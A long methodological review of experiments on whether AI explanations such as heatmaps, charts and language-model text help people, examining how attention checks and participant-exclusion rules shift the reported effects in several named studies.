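The task alone can change whether explanations appear to help. Colin and colleagues used the same checks for all three sets of images, and heatmaps helped with two sets but not with the third, which showed foxes. Zimmermann and colleagues tried a harder version of their task, in which the two photographs to choose between activated the unit less extremely. Accuracy fell sharply, and with generated images it was close to chance.

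The two studies also gave their comparison groups different amounts of help. Participants without heatmaps in Colin and colleagues' study saw 15 images with the classifier's answers. The baseline group in Sixt and colleagues' study saw 50 images sorted by the network's confidence, which makes patterns much easier to spot. The same heatmap could therefore outperform the first baseline but not the second.

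We can't tell from these data whether the checks also mattered, because none of the three studies reports results for the same task with and without the participants who failed them.

Some recent studies report results both with and without the excluded participants. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, which tested written explanations of AI visualisations, the estimates barely changed when the researchers dropped the 41% of people who had failed a check. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) made the same comparison in three experiments on charts that show uncertainty, which did not involve AI explanations. The results were essentially the same in two of them. In the third, three estimates crossed the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect (a 95% credible interval that excludes zero), but the differences were small, averaging under 2.5%.

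The researchers had preregistered an unusual plan for that study to exclude people who failed the attention check only if those people "meaningfully skewed" the results. In the end they kept everyone. The rule avoids discarding data for no reason, but it lets the researchers decide how much skew is meaningful after they have seen the results.

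## Heatmaps for finding defects, analysed under every combination of three rules

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps on factory workers, radiologists and crowdworkers. They had three rules for excluding people who finished the task, and published the result under every combination of those rules. Among the crowdworkers, half of whom are missing from the main analysis, heatmaps improved performance by 4.8 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the rules.

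### Inspecting circuit boards and chest X-rays

In 2021, workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs. They could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one, and they saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. One randomly chosen group, the "black-box" group, saw only the score. The other also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the board that looked least like a faultless board. Both groups saw the same scores, so the difference between their results is an explanation effect.

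Only 28 of the boards had a defect, so someone who approved everything would be right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives faultless and defective boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless boards approved + share of defective boards rejected).

Approving every board now scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%. The AI alone, with a cutoff of 90, approved 169 of the 172 faultless boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones, which gives 95.6%.

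Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk did the same task in 2021. In 2024, radiologists in the United States did a similar task with 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. The AI for the X-ray task was weaker, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%.

| | Factory workers | Radiologists | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 56 | 122 | 861 |
| Analysed | 48 | 113 | 430 |
| Balanced accuracy, black-box AI | 88.6% | 79.1% | 81.4% |
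| Balanced accuracy, AI with heatmap | 96.3% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| Effect of heatmaps (points) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.3 to 12.0 | 1.1 to 8.3 | 2.8 to 9.7 |

The 430 crowdworkers include 142 who had no AI at all and averaged 72.4%. The effect of heatmaps comes from the other 288.

### How 861 crowdworkers became 430

The researchers admitted US workers with an approval rating above 95%. They paid $5, plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how many defects a person found. The sample then shrank in four steps:

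- 117 people did not complete the study
- 152 failed a tutorial on how to use the interface
- 92 ran out of time
- 70 met the researchers' definition of "obvious misbehavior".

Participants took the tutorial before random assignment. The last two exclusion steps came after assignment and applied three preregistered rules. The first rule removed anyone who ran out of time. The second removed anyone who had marked no board as defective, which applied to 69 of the 70 people removed in the last step. The third removed anyone whose balanced accuracy was more than three standard deviations below their group's average, which applied to one person.

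The first two rules removed similar numbers of people from the two groups with AI. In the black-box group 26 people ran out of time, as did 31 in the heatmap group, and another 21 in each group had approved everything.

### Eight versions of the result

The table shows the effect of heatmaps on crowdworkers' balanced accuracy under each combination of rules, as Senoner and colleagues report in their supplement. The intervals for the first seven rows are calculated from the reported standard errors.

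| Ran out of time | Marked nothing defective | Far below group average | People | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | kept | 388 | 6.3 | 2.8 to 9.9 |
| removed | kept | kept | 331 | 4.8 | 0.9 to 8.8 |
| kept | removed | kept | 342 | 7.0 | 3.7 to 10.2 |
| kept | kept | removed | 387 | 6.6 | 3.0 to 10.1 |
| removed | removed | kept | 289 | 5.9 | 2.5 to 9.4 |
| removed | kept | removed | 330 | 5.1 | 1.2 to 9.0 |
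| kept | removed | removed | 341 | 7.2 | 4.0 to 10.4 |
| removed | removed | removed | 288 | 6.3 | 2.8 to 9.7 |

The effect is positive and statistically significant in every row, but the largest estimate is 50% larger than the smallest. The share of defects found follows the same pattern, with gains of 8.8 to 13.0 percentage points. If the study had not been preregistered, a researcher could have obtained the most impressive result by keeping the people who ran out of time and removing the other two kinds, and could have given a plausible reason for doing so.

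The estimate is 6.3 points both with nobody removed and with all three rules applied, but this is partly luck, because the rules shift the estimate in opposite directions. Removing the people who approved everything always raised it, by 0.6 to 1.2 points. These people scored exactly 50% whichever group they were in, so they diluted the difference between the groups.

Removing the people who ran out of time always lowered the effect, by between 1.0 and 1.5 points. If most of them had stopped paying attention, removing them should have raised it. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that, among them, the heatmap group outscored the black-box group by about 14 to 20 points. Perhaps many of them were slow and careful and made good use of the heatmaps. The time limit was generous, since a typical participant spent about 4.5 seconds on each board and would have finished in 15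 minutes, but people who checked every component could still have run out of time.

Another possible explanation is that the heatmap group simply got through more boards before time ran out. That could have improved their results if unreached boards counted as errors, but the researchers don't explain how they scored those boards.

### The same points, a different standardised effect

The rules matter more when the effect is measured in standard deviations, as it is in most meta-analyses. Removing very low scorers can widen the gap between the groups and also narrows the spread of scores, and both changes increase the standardised effect. The reported standard errors imply an effect of 0.35 standard deviations with nobody removed and 0.43 with all three rules applied, although the raw difference is 6.3 points in both cases. Across all combinations of the rules, the standardised effect ranges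 from about 0.27 to 0.48.

All of these are large for the field. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles and found that explanations improved performance by an average of only 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone. The average was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Excluding participants after random assignment, or excluding more than 10% of them, can raise a study's risk rating. In the crowdworker experiment, the three rules removed 27% of the people who had passed the tutorial and finished.

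That would normally be a reason to distrust a large effect, but the exclusions did not create this one, since even the smallest estimate in the table is about three times Haag's average. The effect is more likely large because of the task. A heatmap that marks the faulty component shows people where to look, which is more useful than most explanations of a loan decision.

### Rules that depend on the score

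Two of the three rules are post-treatment exclusions of the most direct kind, because they use the outcome itself to decide whom to remove.

In the crowdworker experiment, the rule excluding people who approved every board seems fairly harmless. It removed equal numbers from the two groups with AI, and the table shows the results without it. The people it removed had ignored the AI, and it kept those who relied on the AI too much. The AI flagged 29 boards as defective, so anyone who copied it would have rejected those boards and stayed in the sample.

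The three-standard-deviations rule has a subtler problem because its cutoff depends on each group's own average, which was higher in the heatmap group. If scores were about equally spread out in both groups, the cutoff was roughly 43% with heatmaps and 37% without. The rule removed one crowdworker, who was in the heatmap group and, by a similar calculation, had scored about 42%. It would have accepted the same score in the black-box group. Removing the crowdworker added about 0.3 points to the effect.

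Methodologists disagree about whether to remove outliers separately within each group. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that this produces too many false positives and advised against it. A reply, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends the practice for cases where a common cutoff would worsen selection bias.

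Karch (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, objects to both methods. When the groups differ, applying one cutoff to both tends to remove low scores from the lower group and high scores from the higher one. In one of Karch's simulations, this made the difference look 18% smaller than it was. Karch recommends keeping outliers and using statistical methods that are less sensitive to them.

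Excluding one person can change the result much more among 56 factory workers than among 388 crowdworkers. The same rule removed a single factory worker from the heatmap group, which raised the effect from 6.3 to 7.7 points when the other two rules also applied. The reported averages imply that this worker found only 8 of the 28 defects. Without the exclusion, the gain in defects found would have been 8.6 points instead of 11.0, narrowly missing statistical significance.

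This worker's result is hard to call "obvious misbehavior". An inspector who misses 20 defects with a heatmap on the screen may be careless or may have misread the colours. Siemens would want to know about either problem before giving heatmaps to its staff.

The exclusion may also have affected a second finding. The researchers had predicted that heatmaps would make people's performance more consistent, and among factory workers, the heatmap group's performance varied significantly less (p = 0.002 for balanced accuracy). But the rule had removed that group's most extreme member. By a rough calculation, including this worker would have almost doubled the group's variance, at least. The published checks cover only the average effect, so they don't show whether the consistency finding would hold with this worker included.

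Otherwise, the results for the two expert groups were fairly stable across all the combinations. The effect on balanced accuracy ranged from 6.3 to 8.1 points for factory workers and was always significant. For radiologists it ranged from 4.0 to 5.3 points and fell just short of significance in one case, when the researchers removed only the radiologist who had given the same answer for all 50 X-rays.

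### People missing from every row

The first row of the table removes nobody under the three rules, but it still leaves out the 152 crowdworkers who failed the tutorial and the 117 who did not complete the study. Together they are 31% of those who started. No combination of the rules can include them, because the researchers do not have a full set of answers from them.

The result describes only people who passed the tutorial, and about a fifth of the participants who didn't drop out failed it. If heatmaps would not have helped those who failed, the average effect across everyone who didn't drop out would be about 5 points instead of 6.3. If heatmaps would have helped them twice as much as those who passed, the average would be about 7.6.

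The dropouts are a greater concern, because some of them may have left after seeing which kind of AI they had. The paper doesn't report when they quit or which groups they were in. If, at worst, all 117 left after random assignment, in equal numbers from the three groups, and would have scored anywhere between 50% and 100%, the true effect could be anywhere from about −3 to +14 points. The lower end would require every dropout to have scored 50% with heatmaps and 100% without, which is extremely unlikely, so the effect is probably still positive. But its size is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest, because they don't account for dropout.

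### Workers, radiologists and crowdworkers compared

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy in all three groups. The researchers added the crowdworkers to see whether people without expertise would also benefit, and they describe the effect as slightly smaller for crowdworkers (6.3 points) than for factory workers (7.7 points).

The data can't establish which of the two groups gained more, since the difference of 1.4 points has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +7. The order also depends on the exclusions. Removing only the people who approved everything gives a gain of 7.0 points for crowdworkers and 6.8 for factory workers. The gap is wider in relative terms, as heatmaps cut the factory workers' average error rate by about two-thirds, from 11.4% to 3.7%, and the crowdworkers' by a third, from 18.6% to 12.4%.

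The groups also improved in different ways. Each cell in the table below gives the black-box group's figure first, then the heatmap group's. The first row is calculated from the other reported averages.

| | Factory workers | Radiologists | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless boards or clear X-rays judged correctly | 95.2% → 99.6% | 67.8% → 77.2% | 96.4% → 97.5% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% → 93.0% | 90.4% → 90.4% | 66.4% → 77.7% |
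| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% → 98.6% | 72.4% → 82.1% | 92.9% → 95.2% |
| Wrong AI predictions accepted | 13.6% → 3.1% | 42.3% → 49.2% | 34.2% → 20.9% |

Crowdworkers improved with heatmaps almost entirely by finding more defects. Radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps than without, and improved only by raising fewer false alarms. The last row measures overreliance, which fell sharply among factory workers and crowdworkers but appeared to rise among radiologists. That rise may be due to chance, because the AI was wrong on only five X-rays and the researchers report no significance test for it. Still, crowdworkers inspecting circuit boards would have been a poor guide to how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong.

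The difference between radiologists and the others could come from the task as much as from the people. Only the factory workers and crowdworkers judged the same images, and the researchers chose board inspection for the crowdworkers because it needs little expertise. Every faultless board of a given type looks the same, so anyone can compare a photograph with the reference picture. Healthy chests vary, and the researchers did not ask crowdworkers to read X-rays. The agreement between factory workers and crowdworkers is therefore evidence that crowdworkers can stand in for experts when the task is mostly comparing an image with a reference, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that depend on training.

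Even for circuit boards, the two groups' results support different advice about whether to involve a person in the inspection. With heatmaps, factory workers averaged 96.3%, slightly better than the AI's 95.6%, and 73% of them beat it. Crowdworkers with heatmaps averaged 87.6%, well below the AI alone and slightly below factory workers without heatmaps. If Senoner and colleagues had tested only crowdworkers, they would have correctly found that heatmaps help, but their data would have favoured letting the AI inspect the boards alone.

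## An attention test hidden inside the explanation

Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps helped crowdworkers under every exclusion rule the researchers applied. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), however, the choice of rule would have determined whether enough participants remained to study. In the second round of data collection, 8.7% of participants failed a standard attention check. Of those who passed, 87% failed to follow an instruction inside an AI's explanation. The researchers first thought this made their data useless, but later concluded that most of these people had taken the task seriously without reading the explanation closely.

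### Predicting which students would drop out

Crowdworkers on Prolific imagined that they worked in a university's student support office. They saw a table with a student's grades, exams, family background and tuition payments, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The records came from a public dataset on students in Portugal, so the researchers knew each student's actual outcome.

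Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw which details had counted for or against graduation, in one of three forms:

- green and red highlighting in the student's table
- a bar chart
- a text that ChatGPT had written from the same figures

The analysis covers 283 people. The group with no explanation (72 people) and the group with highlighting (74 people) apparently came from the first round, and the other two groups from the second.

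In *Not All Trust is the Same*, the same team (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) later compared what seem to be the first-round participants with 152 people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. The team removed nobody for inattention. Choosing before seeing the prediction raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by about 58%, although earlier research had suggested it would make people more careful. Highlighting was associated with higher self-reported trust among people who chose first and slightly lower trust among the rest. How people use explanations when they choose first may therefore not carry over to systems that show the AI's answer immediately.

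### What each check would leave

The standard attention check was an ordinary questionnaire item, while the hidden one was an instruction, placed inside one of the explanations, to pick the wrong answer. To pass the hidden check, participants had to read far enough to find the instruction and then change an answer they believed was correct. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and group sizes.

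| Rule for the second round | People left | Share of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 150 | 100% |
| Require the questionnaire item | 137 | 91% |
| Require both checks | 18 | 12% |

The researchers used the middle rule. They had assumed participants would look at every explanation with equal care, so the hidden check seemed at first to have ruined their comparison of ways to present explanations.

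Three findings changed the researchers' minds. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's prediction, so they had not been ignoring the AI. People who answered quickly did no worse than people who took longer. In every trial with the hidden instruction, the participant's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it, so the participant had no obvious reason to read on.

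The rise in accuracy doesn't show that the explanations had any effect, because people could have achieved it by considering the AI's prediction without reading the explanation. It does show that they were working on the task, which is enough to reject the idea that the data were worthless.

### What predicted reading time and changes of mind

The researchers modelled how long people took over their second decision. People took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. They took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Each doubling of the time spent on the first choice went with 26% more time on the second. Neither experience with AI nor knowledge of universities significantly predicted the time people took.

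Few people can have read the texts in full. The paper's example is about 270 words long, which would take 68 seconds to read at 238 words a minute, the speed assumed in *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of explanations for AI answers about images. The model's baseline for a second decision was about 4 seconds, which implies roughly 16 seconds with a text. If the second round had 15 students, as the first did, reading every text would have taken 17 minutes. People who chose first in the first round finished the whole study in 16.4 minutes on average.

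The model also shows why participants are hard to sort into readers and non-readers. Only about a quarter of the variation in time that it could not explain was between people, and nearly all the rest was between decisions by the same person. Someone who skips one explanation may well study the next, so a single hidden instruction is a noisy test of what that person usually does.

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation (95% interval 1.2 to 21) and 6.5 times as high with a text (2.0 to 22), so both estimates are imprecise. Highlighting had no significant effect. People who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to abandon it.

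Time spent on the second decision did not significantly predict switching after controlling for the type of explanation. People may therefore have found a long explanation persuasive without reading much of it. The switching rates in the next table are consistent with this. An ideal explanation would lead people to switch often when the AI is right and rarely when it is wrong.

| | AI right, first choice wrong | AI wrong, first choice right |
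|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

For people with no experience of AI, the text was almost as convincing when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The researchers did not test the differences between these subgroups for significance.

The comparison between types of explanation has another weakness. If the bar charts and texts were used only in the second round, people were not randomly assigned between those groups and the other two. The questionnaire item was also used to exclude people only in the second round. Removing 13 of 150 people could not produce effects this large, but other differences between the rounds might explain part of them.

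### Careless, uninterested or unwilling?

Carelessness, in the sense of clicking at random, can't explain most of the failures. First choices were right 65.5% of the time overall and 67% in the first round, which implies about 64% in the second. If all 119 people who failed the hidden check had guessed, average accuracy in the second round could not have exceeded 57%, even if the other 18 had been right about every student.

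The questionnaire item may still have caught careless participants. *Attention! Do We Really Need Attention Checks?* compared people who passed and failed a simple check in five experiments on repeated choices, with 1,519 participants in total. The two groups behaved differently from the first trial. This is a reason to look separately at the 13 people who failed the ordinary item, but it is much weaker evidence about the 119 who passed it.

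The data fit better with participants sensibly skipping text. According to Prolific's *Failed attention checks*, people often skip whatever seems unnecessary to read, and this doesn't make their data bad. Professionals describe doing the same. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV care clinicians a mock-up that estimated a patient's risk of treatment failure. The clinicians mostly wanted an explanation when the AI's estimate differed from their own, and one doubted they would click for more detail if the two matched. However, the clinicians were commenting on a prototype, and the study did not observe them at work.

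Skipped explanations can't account for all of the halved decision time, because the estimate covers all four groups, including the one that had no explanation to skip. Some of the extra time after a disagreement must have gone into thinking about the decision itself. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 19 intensive-care physicians, who made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. But nearly all the difference was on the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant in such a small sample. So surprising advice attracts attention, but it is less certain that the attention goes to the explanation.

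People who read explanations only after disagreeing with the AI will miss every error they share with it. If people are right 65% of the time, the AI is right 73% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in about one in six of the cases where they agree. These readers will also miss objectionable reasons for correct predictions. The example text states that being male slightly lowered one student's predicted chance of graduating, but a participant who already expected that student to graduate had little reason to read that far. Skipping the explanation is efficient for someone trying to get the answer right, but it is a failure for someone who is supposed to be checking the AI for bias.

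Finally, people may have seen the instruction and refused to follow it. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, studied instructed items in web surveys and found that 61% of the people who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. More people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check. Participants in the student study had a better reason to refuse than people in most surveys, because obeying meant recording a prediction they thought was false. They could easily have taken the instruction for an error by the AI, in which case ignoring it would show the independence that researchers hope to see, and obeying it would look much like overreliance.

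Prolific users generally follow odd instructions that they can't miss. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 of them decide whether to grant parole, sometimes with AI advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The attention checks replaced the details of the case with an instruction to give a particular answer. Everyone passed every check. This makes it less plausible that Prolific users refuse all such instructions, but these participants did not have to give up a correct answer to comply. The checks also did not test whether participants read the bias charts, since the instructions were not in them.

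Skipping is probably the main cause of the failures in the student study, though an unknown number came from refusal. The time participants spent on the instruction screen could help separate the two. Someone who left a long text after three seconds almost certainly never reached the instruction, while someone who stayed for a minute and kept the same answer may have rejected it. Researchers could also ask participants afterwards whether they had noticed anything strange. A faulty check can also cause a high failure rate, as probably happened in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*

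By Prolific's own standards, the hidden instruction was a poor basis for rejecting anyone's work. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* requires a check to test attention to the question itself more than to the instructions above it. In studies of five minutes or longer, researchers can reject a submission only if the person failed at least two checks, and the 119 people had each failed one. These rules cover whether a submission is accepted, so researchers may still exclude someone from an analysis.

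### What question would each sample answer?

The results from the 137 people who passed the questionnaire item can show what happens when people are free to ignore a system's explanations. An office planning to install such a system needs to know this, since its staff would probably skip some explanations too.

Results from the 18 people who passed both checks could at best show how explanations affect people who follow instructions and read explanations closely even when the AI agrees with them. With about nine people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 1.4 standard deviations, while Haag's average effect of explanations on performance was 0.09. Excluding people who failed the hidden check would also bias the comparison, because it is a post-treatment exclusion: an instruction may be easier to find in one type of explanation than in another. The first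 round had no hidden check, so comparing the rounds would mean comparing 18 heavily selected people with 146 unselected ones.

Those 18 might not be the people explanations affect most, because the hidden instruction resembles the trap items that did not identify strong responders in Lundmark and colleagues' analysis.

Selecting trials instead of people is a better way to study explanations that matter to a decision. The researchers did this when they analyzed switching. They kept all the participants but used only the trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first choice. Participants made that choice before they saw the explanation, so the explanation could not affect whether that trial counted. Explanations from earlier trials might have influenced later first choices, but that is a much smaller problem than dropping 87% of the participants. The hidden check doesn't measure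 how carefully people read in these trials, because it appeared only when the AI agreed with their first choice.

### Making people read, or measuring whether they would

Some researchers avoid the problem by requiring people to engage with explanations. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), participants had to identify one feature that counted for the AI's prediction and one that counted against it before they could move on. The button stayed inactive for five seconds to discourage guessing. In supplementary experiments, *Believing without Seeing* made people wait long enough to read the explanation, usually 10 to 40 seconds. Both methods keep careless readers in the sample, though a timer can't make anyone read. They also change the treatment, so the results apply to explanations that people have to deal with. A product that lets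 users click past explanations may not achieve the same effect.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compared two versions of a planning tool and kept only participants who, among other conditions, had opened the explanation interface at least once. This rule removes people who never saw what the study was testing, but it can bias the comparison, because a more inviting version will keep more of the reluctant users in the sample.

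Measuring attention before the experiment avoids this bias. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* proposes that everyone first read the same short passage and answer factual questions about it. In replications of several survey experiments, treatment effects were stronger among people who did well on these questions, and adding the passage did not significantly change the effects. An explanation study could use a sample explanation as the passage and give it to the comparison group too, so that researchers could identify likely skippers in both groups. The method would work less well if attention depends mainly on the decision at hand, as the variation in the student study suggests. Someone who reads a sample explanation carefully because questions will follow may still ignore the real ones whenever the AI agrees with them.

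## A simple attention check that a third of participants failed

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 128 people whether 2010 came after 1990, and 41 of them (32%) failed. This check was much simpler than the one in the student study, where participants could easily miss an instruction hidden inside an explanation. The date question was probably faulty, but it did little damage because the researchers had preregistered a main analysis that included everyone, regardless of their check results.

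### Seven visualisations, with and without text

The experiment tested whether text written by a language model helps people understand AI visualisations. Participants, recruited on Prolific in August 2026, saw each of seven visualisations twice, once without text and once with an explanation by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beneath it. The visualisations included a chart of what drives a credit model's predictions and a heatmap of a circuit board. Half of the participants saw the versions without text first.

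Each time, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction. Average understanding rose from 3.61 without text to 3.96 with it, and average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The median participant's ratings changed much less, by 0.14 points on each measure, which is equivalent to rating one of the seven visualisations one step differently. About a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the text.

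Of the 137 people who started, only eight dropped out, all within a minute and before seeing a visualisation. Another left too many trust ratings blank.

### What went wrong with the date question?

| Check | People who failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did 2010 come after 1990? | 41 | 32.0% |
| A comprehension question with several answers to select | 18 | 14.1% |
| Does 6 + 19 = 15? | 10 | 7.8% |
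| At least one of the three | 53 | 41.4% |

Truss and colleagues thought that a faulty question was more likely than 41 inattentive people. They gave three further reasons:

- 27 of the 41 passed both of the other checks.
- Their median completion time was 14.5 minutes, close to the 15.2 minutes of those who passed.
- The text helped them about as much. Their understanding rose by 0.42 points, against 0.32 for those who passed, and their trust by 0.25 against 0.26.

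The last two reasons are fairly weak. Careless people aren't always fast. And because one group had only 41 people, the true gain in understanding could have been about 0.2 points smaller among those who failed the check.

The arithmetic question is better evidence. If both questions had two possible answers, people who guessed would fail each one half the time. Ten arithmetic failures suggest about 20 guessers, who would also produce about ten failures on the date question, leaving 31 unexplained. A habit of agreeing can't explain those 31 either, because someone who says yes to everything would pass the date question and fail the arithmetic one, if the questions were worded as the paper describes.

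Some of the 41 people who failed the date question were probably careless, since 34% of them also failed another check, compared with 14% of those who got the date right (p = 0.010). But without the date question, only 26 people would have failed any check, about half as many as with it.

The researchers could not recover the answer options from their exported data, so they could not rule out an error in the scoring or the order of the options. A simple reversal of the answer key is implausible, because it would mean the other 87 people got the date wrong. Confusing wording, or a scoring error that affected only some participants, would be more plausible.

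### Why dropping 53 people changed so little

The researchers repeated the analysis with only the 75 people who passed all three checks. They did the same for a smaller study from October 2025, which used the same survey and checks but with texts written by an older model, GPT-4o. The table shows how much the text raised each rating.

| | Everyone | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 study | 128 people | 75 people |
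| Understanding | 0.352 | 0.378 |
| Trust | 0.256 | 0.278 |
| 2025 study | 63 people | 41 people |
| Understanding | 0.433 | 0.429 |
| Trust | 0.299 | 0.265 |

Every estimate is significant at p < 0.001. Excluding participants raised both effects slightly in 2026 and lowered both slightly in 2025, as we would expect from chance.

The design explains much of this stability. Each participant rated the visualisations with and without text, so dropping a person removes one set of ratings from each side of the comparison. The same people remain on both sides, so exclusions can't create the false effects that arise when two groups lose different people. Exclusions can still change whose average effect the study measures.

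Together, the three checks also did no better than random removal at finding noisy participants. Removing 41.4% of a sample at random makes the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, 1/√(1 − 0.414) ≈ 1.31 times as large. The standard error for understanding rose by almost exactly this factor, from 0.041 to about 0.054, and the one for trust rose slightly more. If the 53 excluded people had answered more erratically than the rest, removing them would have raised the standard errors by less.

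### The comparison in which the rule mattered

Participants' second set of ratings may depend on their first, because someone who has read how to interpret a heatmap still knows how when the text is gone. The researchers had therefore also preregistered an analysis of only each person's first set of ratings, which compares people who saw text with people who did not.

| First pass only | Everyone | Passed every check |
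|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.349 (p = 0.004) | 0.464 (p = 0.004) |
| Trust | 0.095 (p = 0.400) | 0.281 (p = 0.055) |

The effect on understanding holds both in the full sample and among the 75 participants who passed the check. The effect on trust is three times as large among those who passed. Both trust estimates are positive, but neither meets the 0.05 threshold. With everyone included, there is little sign that the text raised trust. A researcher who had planned to analyse only those who passed could have reported that the main result nearly reached significance.

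This comparison can't establish that the text raises trust among people who pay attention. For the average over everyone to be 0.095, the effect among the 53 who failed must have been about −0.17. By a rough calculation, the effect was 0.45 points higher among people who passed, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.9. That is borderline evidence of a difference, it comes from one of several comparisons, and the groups were defined partly by a faulty question.

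The full data also count against it. When the same 53 people are compared with themselves, the text raised their trust by about 0.22 points. More likely, the participants who failed and had started without text happened to give high ratings in general. Such habits can distort a comparison of first passes, but comparing each person's two passes cancels them out.

The first-pass estimate for everyone has a similar problem. These are the average trust ratings, with the second pass calculated from the reported figures:

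| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no text first | 3.83 (no text) | 4.10 (text) |
| Saw text first | 3.92 (text) | 3.69 (no text) |

Trust rose by about a quarter of a point when the text appeared and fell by about as much when it disappeared. Over both passes, the group that started without text gave ratings 0.16 points higher. If that gap was due to chance, it made the first-pass effect look too small. But people may have exaggerated the difference once they had seen both versions and could guess what the study was about, in which case the small first-pass effect is closer to the truth. Excluding people who failed the checks doesn't help tell these explanations apart.

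Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on trust depends on comparing participants with themselves. They attribute the loss of significance to lower precision rather than a changed estimate, but this explanation is only partly right. An effect of 0.256 would still have been significant with the first-pass standard error of 0.112 (p ≈ 0.02), so the smaller estimate matters too.

If the checks came after the first pass, the version people had seen might also have affected who failed them. The paper doesn't report where the checks appeared or how the 53 were divided between the two orders.

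### When attentive people fail

A false failure is an attentive person who fails a check. If false failures happen at random, excluding these people costs money and reduces precision but doesn't bias the result. The 27 people who failed only the date question are a reasonable guess at the false failures here. Dropping them as well as the other 26 makes the confidence intervals about 17% wider than dropping only those 26.

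A check that rejects a particular kind of person does more harm than one that rejects people at random, because a larger sample won't correct the bias. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* (Siritzky, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people whom attention checks would exclude with 919 they would keep. The groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including measures of ADHD symptoms, autism, anxiety and conscientiousness. This evidence is hard to interpret, because people who weren't reading would also have given unreliable answers about their symptoms. But if the answers were reliable, the checks would exclude people who were reading.

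In the visualisation study, the text helped people who rarely used explainable AI tools more than those who used them often. A check that inexperienced people tended to fail would therefore have made the text look less useful than it was. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* warns that simply excluding participants who fail a check can bias an experiment when something affects both attentiveness and the outcome. It recommends adjusting for such variables, which researchers can do only if they have measured them.

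Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, propose a way to correct for false failures and for inattentive people who pass by luck. It needs three checks whose errors are unrelated. People then pass two checks together more often than chance only because some people are attentive and others aren't:

covariance of two checks = d₁ × d₂ × q × (1 − q).

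Here q is the share of attentive people, and each d is how much more often attentive people pass that check than inattentive people do. Three checks are enough to solve for q. Dividing the effect among everyone by q then gives the effect among attentive people.

They applied this correction to an experiment in which 376 people read a news article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. An article that stressed public safety instead of free speech lowered support for allowing the rally by 35.9 percentage points among all participants and by 39.7 points among those who passed all four attention checks. The corrected estimate was 47.9 points, which implies that about 75% of participants were attentive. The confidence intervals overlap a lot, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

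The method assumes that the treatment has no average effect on inattentive people. In the survey experiments that Lundmark and colleagues analysed, the average effect was 0.02 among people who failed the attention check, a third of the 0.06 among those who passed. Either inattentive people took in some of the treatment, which would violate the assumption, or perhaps a third of those who failed were attentive.

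The correction would probably not have worked for the visualisation study. From the reported counts, only two people failed both the comprehension and the arithmetic question, when 1.4 would be expected by chance. The correlation between these two checks was about 0.05, compared with 0.41 to 0.47 for the checks in the rally experiment. Either at least one of the two checks was poor at identifying inattentive people, or there were very few such people.

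### Testing a check before relying on it

A pilot study can catch a bad question cheaply. In Morning Consult's *using effective attention checks in surveys*, failure rates varied from under 1% to over 50% depending on the question. The question with the highest failure rate told people to select one item from a list, then told them to ignore that instruction and select two particular items. Many of those who failed had picked only one of the two.

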